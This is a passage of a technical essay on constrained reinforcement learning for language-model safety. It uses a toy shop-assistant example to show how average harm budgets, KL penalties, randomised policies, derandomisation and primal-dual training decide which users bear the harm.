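*Qini Curves for Multi-Armed Treatment Rules* (Sverdrup, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how the knapsack solution changes when there are more than two options. The rule ranks each step from one option to a costlier one by its extra reward per unit of extra cost, then takes the steps in that order until the budget runs out. It excludes any option that would stop these ratios from decreasing, because some mixture of other options gives more reward for the same cost.

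Suppose the assistant can also give a partial answer to type D questions, with a reward of 7 and a cost of 0.10. Moving from a refusal to the partial answer adds 70 units of reward per unit of cost. Moving from the partial answer to the full one adds only $3/0.40=7.5$, below the price of 10. The assistant therefore gives the partial answer, which lowers the expected cost for D from 0.50 to 0.10. This frees enough of the budget to answer 62.5% of the questions about drain cleaner, and the average reward rises slightly, to 1.03.

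If the partial answer had a reward of only 4, moving to the full answer would add $6/0.40=15$ units of reward per unit of cost. That is above 10, so the assistant would go back to giving full answers, at a cost of 0.50. A safer alternative protects type D users only if it keeps enough of the reward.

### Training with a penalty for departing from a reference model

Developers rarely train a language model on reward alone. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty preserves the quality of the language and discourages the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

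$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

A coefficient $\beta>0$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a fixed price $\lambda$ and a single query, let $s(y)=r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)$. Training then looks for the distribution that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,s(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Define a candidate solution by reweighting the reference model:

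$$\pi_\lambda(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $s(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\lambda(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)+\beta\log Z(x)$. With this in place of $s(y)$, the objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the unique best policy for that $\lambda$ is $\pi_\lambda$, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot\exp((r-\lambda c)/\beta)$.

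*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) and Chittepu and colleagues' work on inference-time alignment derive this formula for language models. Both assume that some policy has an average cost strictly below the budget, which ensures that the right Lagrange multiplier turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) adds that the constrained problem has only one optimal policy, because the penalty makes the objective strictly concave, so ties like the one for type C no longer leave the policy undetermined.

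For the shop, suppose that the reference model answers every type of query half of the time. The formula then gives the probability of answering as

$$a(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-\lambda c(x))/\beta}}.$$

With $\beta=1$ and the original budget of 0.010, the average cost equals the budget when $\lambda$ is about 15.8. For type D, the net score is then about $10-15.8\times 0.50=2.1$, and the assistant answers about 89% of the time.

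| Policy | λ | A | B | C | D | Expected cost for D | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.0085 |
| Optimum, β = 10 | 0 | 52% | 52% | 52% | 73% | 0.37 | 0.00996 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 15.8 | 73% | 66% | 36% | 89% | 0.45 | 0.010 |
| Optimum, no penalty | 10 | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.010 |

The penalty makes the rule gradual but doesn't change its direction. At $\beta=1$, type D still accounts for about 45% of the average cost, and its users bear an average cost of about 45 times the budget. The price is higher than without the penalty because the assistant answers more drain cleaner questions, leaving less of the budget for everything else.

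The reference model was already within the budget, with an average cost of 0.0085. Training at $\beta=1$ raises that average only slightly, but it raises the expected cost for type D from 0.25 to 0.45 and lowers it for type C from 0.05 to 0.036. People who ask about poisonous gas would have been safer with the reference model, although they would have received fewer useful answers.

Requiring the trained model to be no more harmful on average than the reference model doesn't prevent this. Huang and colleagues require average safety to improve on the reference model by a margin that the developer chooses. With a margin of zero, the shop's average cost could not exceed 0.0085. The price would rise to about 18.4, and the assistant would still answer 69% of the questions about poisonous gas. The expected cost for those users would rise from 0.25 under the reference model to 0.35, even though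 the overall average would be the same.

### One price for every query

In all of these versions, $\lambda$ is a single number applied to every prompt, though Dai and colleagues adjust it during training. Du and colleagues describe the method as ordinary reinforcement learning with $r-\lambda c$ as the reward. A harmful answer is therefore worth giving, however high its cost, whenever its reward exceeds $\lambda c$. If $\lambda$ is 10, an answer with a cost of 1 needs a reward above 10, and an answer with a cost of 5 needs a reward above 50.

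Raising $\lambda$ lowers the expected cost of each query or leaves it unchanged. Under the KL penalty, the rate of decrease equals the variance of the cost across the policy's responses to that query, divided by $\beta$. Chittepu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the average over all queries. If the policy almost always gives the same response to a query, the variance is close to zero, so a small increase in $\lambda$ changes the expected cost very little. This is true of type D at $\lambda=0$, where the reward of 10 makes the assistant answer 99.995% of the time. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 15.8 only reduces that to 89%, whereas the figure for type C falls from 73% to 36%.

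Protecting type D through the price alone would require reducing harm almost everywhere else. With $\beta=1$, the price would have to be about 27.8 to bring type D's expected cost down to 0.010. The average cost would then be 0.0037, leaving more than 60% of the budget unused. Limits on individual queries would instead require a separate price for each query whose limit matters, and would also reduce reward somewhat.

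Chittepu and colleagues tested the use of a single $\lambda$ on real models by varying its value and picking the response with the highest $r-\lambda c$ from several samples. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, their method set $\lambda$ to 0.6. Lower values exceeded the budget, and higher values met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. This supports the theory for averages, but the plots of this test show average helpfulness and average cost, not whether a few prompts accounted for most of the harm.

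Using a fixed penalty weight instead of an adjustable one doesn't necessarily make the constraint more specific to individual responses. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed weight, but its training procedure applies the penalty only when the mean cost of a batch of responses exceeds $d$. A very harmful response in an otherwise harmless batch can therefore go unpenalized.

### When does the budget not concentrate harm?

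A budget is *slack* if the most rewarding policy would meet it anyway, and a slack budget has no effect on where harm falls. Kalashnov and colleagues cover this case in their result that either the budget is large enough to treat everyone who benefits or the optimal policy spends all of it. With a budget of 0.020, the shop's assistant answers everything and the price is zero. Type D still has an expected cost of 0.50, but its share of the total harm is 29% instead of half, because the assistant no longer withholds answers about drain cleaner.

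An optimal policy also has no reason to concentrate its harm budget when the ratios of reward to cost are equal. Suppose the rewards for B, C and D are changed to 0.4, 2 and 10, so that each gives 20 units of reward per unit of cost. Every policy that always answers type A and uses all of the remaining budget now has an average reward of 0.91. One such policy always answers B and D and answers C 12.5% of the time, as before. Another always answers C, answers half of B and refuses all of D. The expected cost for D can be anything from zero to 0.50 without changing the average reward, so the developer could protect the users who send D queries without losing any reward. But the optimisation doesn't favour the policy that protects them unless the developer adds a reason to. A KL penalty would also settle the choice, though not necessarily in those users' favour.

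A policy may also be too coarse to pick out the queries with the best ratios. *Individualized treatment rules under stochastic treatment cost constraints* (Qiu, Carone and Luedtke, 2022) studies medical rules that use only a summary of each patient, such as body mass index instead of height and weight. Each group the rule can distinguish then becomes one item in the knapsack, and its ratio is the group's average reward divided by its average cost.

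If the assistant can't tell C from D, the combined group has a ratio of about 13.8. After type B, 0.006 of the budget is left, enough to answer 46% of the group. The expected cost for D falls to 0.23, because questions about drain cleaner now take up part of the budget that went to D. Confusing types doesn't always lower the expected cost for D, however. If the assistant confuses D with B instead, the combined ratio is about 33, the assistant answers the whole group, and the expected cost for D is back at 0.50. If it can't distinguish any of the four types, it answers all of them 59% of the time, and the expected cost for D is 0.29.

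A modern language model can easily tell a question about coffee from one about poisonous gas, but it often can't infer why someone is asking. A parent who wants to prevent an accident and a person who wants to cause one may type the same words, and the policy has to treat them alike. The reward of 10 and the cost of 0.50 are then averages over both kinds of user. The harm from an answer may also fall on someone who never used the assistant.

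## Why are optimal policies randomised, and what does that mean for one user?

The budget runs out partway through type C, so the shop's optimal policy answers only one in eight questions about drain cleaner, chosen at random. These questions are all the same type, so nothing about the customers explains why one gets an answer and another doesn't. Optimal policies can also randomise in sequential problems, where a linear programme shows how much randomness they need.

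### Occupation measures

The *occupation measure* of a policy gives how often each state and action occur together. With a discount factor $\gamma$, it is

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\;a_t=a\}\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$, and 0 otherwise. For single questions and answers this is just $\rho(x,y)=p(x)\,\pi(y|x)$, the share of interactions in which query $x$ gets response $y$. Under the shop's optimal policy, answered questions about drain cleaner make up 0.01 of all interactions and refused ones make up 0.07.

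Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these numbers, so the CMDP becomes a linear programme:

$$\max_{\rho\ge 0}\;\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d,$$

$$\sum_a\rho(s',a)=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,\rho(s,a)\quad\text{for every state }s'.$$

Here $\mu(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$, and $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability of moving there from $s$ after action $a$. The second line is a balance condition, which requires the time a policy spends in a state to equal how often it starts there plus how often it moves there.

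Dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by its total over all actions in state $s$ turns a solution back into a policy, $\pi(a|s)$. This policy is *stationary*, meaning it uses the same probabilities every time it is in a given state. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, trace the linear-programming approach to Kallenberg's work of 1983 and Altman's 1999 book, among others. They also use an earlier result that every policy, even one that depends on the whole history, has the same occupation measure as some stationary policy, so it is enough to search among stationary policies. Guo and Song (2011), in *Discounted Continuous-Time Constrained Markov Decision Processes in Polish Spaces*, make the same conversion for systems that change in continuous time.

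### How much randomness does a budget need?

Suppose the shop's assistant always answers types A and D but randomises on two types, answering 75% of questions about bleach and 25% of those about drain cleaner. Its average cost is exactly 0.010 and its average reward is 0.98. Answering every bleach question would raise the average cost by 0.001, and answering only 12.5% of drain cleaner questions would lower it by the same amount. Together, these changes keep the average cost at 0.010 and raise the average reward to 1.02. With one cost limit and two random choices, it is always possible to shift the probabilities in a way that keeps the average cost fixed and doesn't lower the reward, until one of the choices is no longer random.

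With $m$ budgets, we can use the same argument to remove random choices until at most $m$ remain. This corresponds to the linear programme having an optimal solution at an *extreme point*, a corner of the set of allowed solutions. If $n$ states can occur, there are $n$ balance equations and $m$ budgets, so at most $n+m$ of the numbers $\rho(s,a)$ are positive at a corner. Each of the $n$ states needs at least one action, which leaves at most $m$ extra actions.

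The shop has four types of query and one budget, so a corner solution has at most five positive numbers. The optimal policy has all five: 0.71 for answering A, 0.20 for answering B, 0.01 for answering D, 0.01 for answering C and 0.07 for refusing C. If a corner solution leaves some of the budget unspent, that amount counts as one of the five. This leaves one number for each type of query, so the policy is deterministic.

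Feinberg and Shwartz prove the bound for problems with countably infinite states in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996), noting that it was already known in several particular cases. The bound depends on the problem being linear, so it doesn't hold under a KL penalty, where the shop's optimal policy randomises on all four types.

A stationary policy that randomises in only one state may still have to make a random choice each time that state comes up. Feinberg and Shwartz also show that another optimal policy makes at most as many random choices along any trajectory as there are constraints. This policy changes over time at first but becomes deterministic and stationary from some step onward.

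For example, the shop could treat all its future queries as one long process with a discount factor of 0.999. The assistant could answer every question about drain cleaner among the first 133 queries, answer with a probability of about 46% if the 134th is one, and refuse all later ones. This has the same expected discounted reward and cost as answering each drain cleaner question with a probability of 12.5%. It needs at most one random choice, but nobody who asks about drain cleaner after the 134th query gets an answer.

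### When is a deterministic policy just as good?

Deterministic policies are not enough in general, for which Feinberg and colleagues cite Frid (1972). They prove that some deterministic stationary policy is optimal if the rewards meet certain technical conditions and the starting distribution and transitions are *atomless*, meaning that no single state ever has positive probability. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) reports a similar pattern for one-step classification, where randomised classifiers can outperform deterministic ones unless the scores have a continuous distribution.

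When states are atomless, a policy can divide a group of similar cases as finely as it needs to. If the state included the exact moment a question arrived, the assistant could answer only the drain cleaner questions that arrived in the first eighth of each second. It would then answer 12.5% of them without randomising. A customer who didn't know the rule would face the same odds as before, but one who knew it could time the question to get an answer.

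A distribution over text can be nearly atomless, though never exactly so. If type C consisted of 1,000 equally common wordings, a deterministic policy could answer 125 of them and refuse the other 875. Its average reward would be 1.02, the same as the randomised policy's.

### One draw per query or one draw for everyone

An optimal randomised policy can also be an average of deterministic ones. Feinberg and colleagues show that, with $m$ constraints, $m+1$ deterministic policies are enough. The shop has one constraint, so it needs two policies. One answers everything, with an average reward of 1.09 and an average cost of 0.017. The other refuses type C, with an average reward of 1.01 and an average cost of 0.009. Weighting them 12.5% and 87.5% gives an average reward of exactly 1.02 and an average cost of exactly 0.010.

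The shop could use these weights to choose a policy at random for each query. Or it could draw once at deployment and keep that policy, which is called a *mixture policy*. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, note that many constrained training algorithms return several deterministic classifiers with a probability for each. The combined classifier draws one of them for every example.

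| | Average cost before the draw | Average cost of the policy in use | Chance of an answer about drain cleaner, one try | Chance of at least one answer in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New draw for each query | 0.010 | 0.010 | 12.5% | 74% |
| One draw at deployment | 0.010 | 0.009 or 0.017 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Always refuse type C | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0% | 0% |

If the policy makes a new draw for each query, a customer who asks ten times gets at least one answer with probability $1-0.875^{10}$, or about 74%. After 35 attempts the probability is 99%. Cotter and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that rejects spam 99% of the time. If it draws independently for each copy, a spammer who sends 300 copies of a message has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

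Repeated asking also makes the average cost per interaction misleading. Suppose every customer with a type C question keeps asking until the assistant answers. They need eight attempts on average, so the shop gets an average of 1.56 queries per customer instead of one. The average cost per interaction is about 0.011, only slightly over the budget, but the average cost per customer is 0.017, the same as if the assistant had never refused anyone. The average per interaction is lower because refusals add queries without adding cost.

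Drawing one policy at deployment prevents this, because asking again gets the same result. But there is a 12.5% chance that the shop gets the policy that answers everything, and then the average cost is 70% over budget for as long as that policy runs. Over a million interactions, drawing a new policy for each query usually keeps the total cost within about 100 of 10,000, while a single draw gives a total of about 9,000 or about 17,000.

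### Is a limit that holds before the draw a guarantee?

Both methods satisfy the expected-cost constraint before any draw. People disagree about whether this counts as a guarantee to the person affected afterwards.

One argument for randomising is that the procedure treats everyone with the same question alike. Every customer who asks about drain cleaner once has a 12.5% chance of an answer and an expected cost of 0.0125, whichever method the shop uses. Cotter and colleagues point out that people often accept a lottery as fair if they consider its mechanism fair, whatever their own result.

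The objection to randomising is that the user is affected by the outcome they actually receive. An answer about drain cleaner has a cost of 0.10, however unlikely the policy was to give it. Cotter and colleagues also discuss the principle that similar individuals should receive similar outcomes. A randomised classifier can violate this principle even with one person, by judging them twice and giving different results. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) raises the same objection.

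According to *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022), legal writing on machine learning typically evaluates systems by individual decisions and the harm they cause, yet relies on summary error rates to judge a model's accuracy. A summary rate describes the odds before a decision, so it can't settle a complaint about a particular outcome.

The same conflict arises in clinical trials, where more is at stake. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes for Response-Adaptive Procedures in Clinical Trials* (Baas, Braaksma and Boucherie, 2024) uses a CMDP to set each new patient's probability of getting each of two treatments. The CMDP maximises the expected number of successes, subject to constraints such as a limit on false positives. Baas and colleagues note that a conventional trial with equal probabilities may give half of its patients the worse treatment, which matters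 more when the illness is severe. They describe the choice of design as a trade-off between individual and collective ethics.

Random allocation in a trial makes the treatment groups comparable and helps doctors learn what to give future patients. The shop's randomness only uses up what is left of the budget, so the case for asking individual customers to accept it is weaker.

If the shop draws a policy for each query, the average cost is still 0.010 (given the same mix of queries), and each draw affects only one response. If the shop instead draws once at deployment, the policy it draws may itself violate the constraint. The developer can work out in advance whether this could happen, because the costs of both policies are known.

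A developer who looked at the result of the draw and declined to run the over-budget policy would always run the one that refuses type C. The reward would then be 1.01, so the extra 0.01 comes entirely from running an over-budget assistant one time in eight. A company with 1,000 such shops, each with its own draw, could expect an average cost close to 0.010, but about 125 shops would still run 70% over budget.

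### The case for deterministic policies and its price

McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, argues that artificial decision-makers must be predictable and trustworthy, and gives a self-driving car that changes lanes at random as a counterexample. Deterministic policies are also easier to implement and help multiple agents coordinate.

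In the shop, the assistant loses little reward if it has to treat all queries of one type alike. The best deterministic policy within the budget refuses type C and earns 1.01, about 1% less than the randomised optimum. But the loss depends on which query type the budget runs out on. With a budget of 0.0039, a randomised policy can answer 97.5% of bleach questions and earn 0.905. Answering all of them would exceed the budget, so a deterministic policy has to refuse them all, and its reward falls to 0.71.

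Ruling out randomness can also change who bears the harm. With a budget of 0.005, the randomised optimum answers 20% of the questions about poisonous gas (type D), while the best deterministic policy refuses them all and answers every bleach question. Switching to the deterministic policy lowers the average reward from 0.93 to 0.91 and the expected cost for type D from 0.10 to zero. With the original budget of 0.010, both kinds of policy always answer type D, so ruling out randomness does not protect those customers.

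The best deterministic policy is also harder to compute. A linear programme finds the best randomised policy efficiently, but McMahan cites a 2000 result by Feinberg that finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. For single queries, the task is the knapsack problem in which items can't be split. The shop has only 16 combinations to check, but each additional type of query doubles the number.

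McMahan's algorithm finds a deterministic policy that stays within the budget and earns a reward as close as desired to the best such policy's. It reverses the problem by computing the lowest cost at which a policy can earn a given reward. In the shop, the minimum cost is 0.009 for a reward of 1.01 and 0.017 for any higher reward, so 1.01 is the most a deterministic policy can earn within a budget of 0.010. In a sequential problem, the algorithm tracks how much reward the policy still has to earn from each state, and rounds these amounts to reduce the number of cases. Rounding the rewards instead of the costs keeps the policy within the budget.

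The same method works for some stricter limits on the cost of a run. It can't handle several constraints at once, a problem that McMahan notes is provably impossible to approximate efficiently in general. The running time is polynomial, but the bound grows with the fifth power of the number of states, so the method is impractical if every possible query to a language model is a separate state.

### Fixing the random choices in advance

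Starting from a randomised policy and removing the randomness takes less computation. Cotter and colleagues compare several ways to do this for classifiers. *Thresholding* makes whichever choice has a probability above one half. For the shop's policy, this means refusing type C, which stays within the budget. With a budget of 0.014, however, the optimal policy answers 62.5% of type C, so thresholding would answer all of it and exceed the budget by 21%.

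*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) accepts that a deterministic classifier may lose some accuracy or mildly violate its fairness constraints. One of its methods keeps the learned multiplier $\lambda$ fixed and picks the best deterministic classifier for that value. In the shop, this method would not determine whether to answer or refuse type C, because both are equally good at $\lambda=10$, even though only refusing meets the budget.

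*Hashing* uses a fixed function to turn each query into a random-looking number between 0 and 1. The assistant would answer a question about drain cleaner if the question's number were at most 0.125. The same text always gets the same result. Cotter and colleagues prove that if no single input is too common, overall rates stay close to those of the original randomised policy with high probability. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) also makes all of its random choices once and then fixes them. Its error bound still holds with high probability when the inputs are spread out, as in a Gaussian distribution.

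In Cotter and colleagues' experiment on law school data, thresholding changed the classifier's objective by 0.099 on test examples, while hashing changed it by 0.001. On COMPAS, a criminal justice dataset, hashing changed it more than thresholding did, by 0.005 compared with 0.002.

Hashing stops people from getting a new result by resubmitting the exact same text, but a spammer can get around it by changing the spaces in a message. Ten different wordings of a question about drain cleaner would again have roughly a 74% chance of getting at least one answer, if their hash values behave like independent draws. Wu and colleagues show that hashing can also lead to very different treatment of similar people. When the original classifier returns yes about half the time, two nearly identical inputs are about as likely to get different results as the same result.

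Wu and colleagues also examine drawing a single threshold for everyone. The assistant would answer a query if the original policy's probability of answering it is at least that threshold. This method preserves the original policy's fairness between similar inputs, but the overall rates can vary more. In the shop, it is the same as making one draw at deployment, because type C gets answers only if the threshold is 0.125 or lower.

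Developers can compromise by grouping similar wordings and giving each group one number. Cotter and colleagues note that larger groups protect better against repeated asking but make the overall rates less accurate. If all of type C forms one group, everyone again shares a single draw. With 100 equally common groups, the average cost would typically be within about 0.0003 of the budget, but would exceed it nearly half the time.

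The shop can avoid that risk by choosing the groups instead of drawing them at random. Answering 12 of the 100 groups keeps the average cost at 0.00996 and earns a reward of 1.0196, almost as much as the randomised policy. But customers whose wording falls into one of the other 88 groups never get an answer, even though answering them would be just as useful and no more harmful.

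## What does Lagrangian training guarantee?

In the shop example, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ of 10 per unit of cost came from a table of four query types with known frequencies, rewards and costs. A developer training a language model has no such table and has to find $\lambda$ during training. This is usually done with a *primal–dual algorithm*, which alternates between adjusting the policy (the primal variable) and adjusting $\lambda$ (the dual variable).

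### The algorithm

Training starts with some policy and a price $\lambda_0\ge 0$. Round $t$ then has three steps:

1. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with $r-\lambda_t c$ as the reward. Call the result $\pi_t$.
2. Sample queries and responses to estimate the average cost, $J_c(\pi_t)$.
3. Raise the price if the average cost exceeds the budget, and lower it if the cost is below the budget:

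$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\{0,\;\lambda_t+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_t)-d)\}.$$

The step size $\eta>0$ scales each change in the Lagrange multiplier. The third step uses only the average cost from each round, so two policies with the same average cost change the multiplier by the same amount, even if one spreads its harm over all queries and the other concentrates it on questions about poisonous gas.

### Strong duality

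Let $g(\lambda)$ be the highest value that the Lagrangian can reach at a given price:

$$g(\lambda)=\max_\pi\;\big[J_r(\pi)+\lambda\,(d-J_c(\pi))\big].$$

Since a policy within the budget never has a reward above its Lagrangian, every price gives an upper bound, $g(\lambda)$, on the reward that any such policy can earn. For the shop, with its budget of 0.010, the bounds are:

| $\lambda$ | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
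|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g(\lambda)$ | 1.09 | 1.055 | 1.02 | 1.025 | 1.03 |

The lowest bound is 1.02, which is also the best reward within the budget. When the two are equal, the problem has *strong duality*, or a *duality gap* of zero. The slope of $g$ at a given price is the budget minus the average cost of the best policy at that price, so the third step of the algorithm moves the price towards the value where the bound is lowest.

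Theorems on strong duality usually assume *Slater's condition*, which requires some policy to have an average cost strictly below the budget. The shop meets this condition because refusing everything has zero cost. Du and colleagues consider the condition reasonable for language models because a model can refuse harmful questions. But if costs are never negative and the budget is zero, no policy meets the condition. With a KL penalty, no finite Lagrange multiplier is then large enough to meet the budget, because the optimal policy at any finite multiplier gives some probability to every response that the reference model can give.

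*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves strong duality for sequential problems under Slater's condition and bounded rewards. Sequential problems are not convex in the policy, so the proof uses occupation measures. If one policy is best for a budget of 0.004 and another for a budget of 0.009, some third policy has an occupation measure halfway between theirs, and therefore has the average of their costs and the average of their rewards. This makes the best reward a concave function of the budget, so each extra unit of budget adds no more reward than the one before. In the shop, the extra reward per unit falls from 50 to 20 to 10, and then to zero, as the budget grows. Concavity and Slater's condition together imply a zero duality gap.

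The theorem assumes that the developer can choose among all randomised policies. If the shop allows only deterministic ones, the best reward within the budget falls to 1.01 but the lowest bound remains 1.02, leaving a gap of 0.01. A neural network can't represent every randomised policy exactly, so Paternain and colleagues consider networks that can match any policy with a total difference in action probabilities of at most $\varepsilon$ in every state. The occupation measures then differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\varepsilon$ for a discount factor of 0.99. They conclude that a flexible enough network loses almost nothing. However, training may still fail to find a good policy that the network can represent, because the problem is not concave in the network's weights.

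*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restates the theorem and infers that a constrained problem seems fundamentally no harder than an unconstrained one, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers. But in the shop, the right multiplier is not enough to find an optimal policy. At $\lambda=10$, the assistant can answer any share of the drain cleaner questions (type C) without changing the Lagrangian, so its average cost can be anything from 0.009 to 0.017. Strong duality ensures that one of these policies is optimal, but maximising $r-10c$ does not favour it over the others.

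### A second average, over rounds of training

Suppose the shop finds the best policy for the current Lagrange multiplier in every round, then updates the multiplier with a step size of 100. The best policy answers everything when the multiplier is just below 10 and refuses type C when it is just above 10.

| Round | Price during the round | Policy | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
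| 1 | 9.95 | answers everything | 0.017 | 1.09 |
| 2 to 8 | 10.65, falling to 10.05 | refuses type C | 0.009 | 1.01 |
| Mean of rounds 1 to 8 | | | 0.010 | 1.02 |

After round 8 the Lagrange multiplier is back at 9.95 and the cycle repeats. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 10 but doesn't stop the cycle. With a step size of 1, the multiplier rises by 0.007 and then falls by 0.001 in each of the next seven rounds, so the assistant still answers everything in one round out of eight.

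The mean over rounds is optimal, and the update rule explains why it meets the budget. The price after each round is at least $\lambda_t+\eta(J_c(\pi_t)-d)$. Adding these inequalities over $T$ rounds gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}J_c(\pi_t)\;\le\;d+\frac{\lambda_T-\lambda_0}{\eta\,T}.$$

If the multiplier stays bounded, the last term shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. In the shop example, the multiplier starts at zero and never exceeds 10.7. The step size is 100, so the mean cost over the first 1,000 rounds is at most about 1% over budget.

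This guarantee applies to a mixture policy that picks one of the $T$ policies at random, but a developer normally deploys the last policy, called the *last iterate*. If training stops after round 1, 9 or 17, the shop deploys an assistant that is 70% over budget. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that any single policy in the mixture may violate the constraints significantly, and that using the mixture requires storing every policy from training. For a language model, that would mean keeping a full copy of the model from each round.

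The second average also weakens the bounds for common queries. If costs are non-negative and the mean over $T$ rounds is at most $d$, the expected cost of query $x$ under a single policy can be as high as $Td/p(x)$, provided its responses can be that harmful. With a budget of 0.001 and 1,000 rounds, this bound is 2 for a query that makes up half the traffic. A budget on the deployed policy would limit that query's expected cost to 0.002.

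### Violations that cancel

If people use the system while it learns, each round affects real users. Suppose the shop serves 1,000 queries in each round. In round 1 their total expected cost is 17, but the budget allows only 10. In each of the next seven rounds the total is 9. The sum over all eight rounds is 80, exactly the budget, because the seven later rounds offset the first.

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, don't consider such cancellation safe in practical applications. They instead add up only the excesses, $\max\{0,J_c(\pi_t)-d\}$. On this measure the shop accumulates 0.007 every eight rounds, so the total grows in proportion to the length of training. Their algorithm guarantees a bound on this total that grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, so 100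 times as many episodes raises the bound only about tenfold.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) proved in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that a regularised primal–dual algorithm can also avoid cancellation, which had been an open question. The total excess grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average excess per round goes to zero. Neither result prevents cancellation between queries, because both concern how far a whole policy's average cost exceeds the budget. Within a round, harmless answers about coffee can still offset harmful ones about gas.

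### Guarantees for the last policy

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy changes gradually with $\lambda$, so the shop no longer jumps between two policies. With $\beta=1$ and a full search for the best policy in every round, a step size of 1,000 removes a little under half of the remaining error in $\lambda$ each round once $\lambda$ is close to 15.8. With a step size above about 4,500, the correction overshoots so far that the error grows. This method, called *dual descent*, produces a single final policy, but the developer has to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem for every change in $\lambda$.

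Updating the policy only slightly in each round takes less computation but can cause oscillation. Consider one player who chooses $x$ to increase the product $xy$ and another who chooses $y$ to decrease it. The solution is $x=y=0$. If both take gradient steps of size $\alpha$, $x$ becomes $x+\alpha y$ and $y$ becomes $y-\alpha x$. Each step multiplies their distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, so they spiral outward, moving about 0.5% further away per step when $\alpha=0.1$.

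Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use the matrix version of this example to explain why standard training can fail to converge. Their *optimistic* method predicts the next policy and Lagrange multiplier, then uses these predictions to update both. In its simplest form, it replaces the current slope $s_t$ with $2s_t-s_{t-1}$, which adds the latest change in the slope and damps the rotation.

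In 2020, Stooke and colleagues tried to damp the Lagrange multiplier's oscillations with PID control, a method engineers use in thermostats and other regulators. The standard update responds to the accumulated excess cost, and PID control adds terms for the current excess and how fast it is changing. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) compared PID control with a standard primal–dual method and two new methods, one regularised and one optimistic. In its experiment, the standard method oscillated and its last policy violated the constraint. PID control hardly oscillated but earned far less reward than the optimum. The two new methods approached a nearly optimal policy that met the constraint.

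Li and colleagues prove that their method's final policy and Lagrange multiplier converge to the optimum at a geometric rate if the developer can adjust the probability of every response directly. They assume Slater's condition, bounded rewards and a reference model that gives every response at least a minimum probability, $p_{\min}$. Language models usually give every response some probability, but there are so many possible responses that $p_{\min}$ is extremely small. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, at least one 100-token response must have a probability below $10^{-450}$. For neural networks, the theorem guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on $p_{\min}$ and on the errors in each update.

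In their experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues kept a standard algorithm for the policy and applied the optimistic correction to the logarithm of $\lambda$. The resulting model met the safety constraint, while standard training ended with worse safety scores. They deliberately chose large step sizes that make standard training unstable, so the comparison supports the claim that optimism adds stability, but it doesn't show that standard training would also fail with smaller steps.

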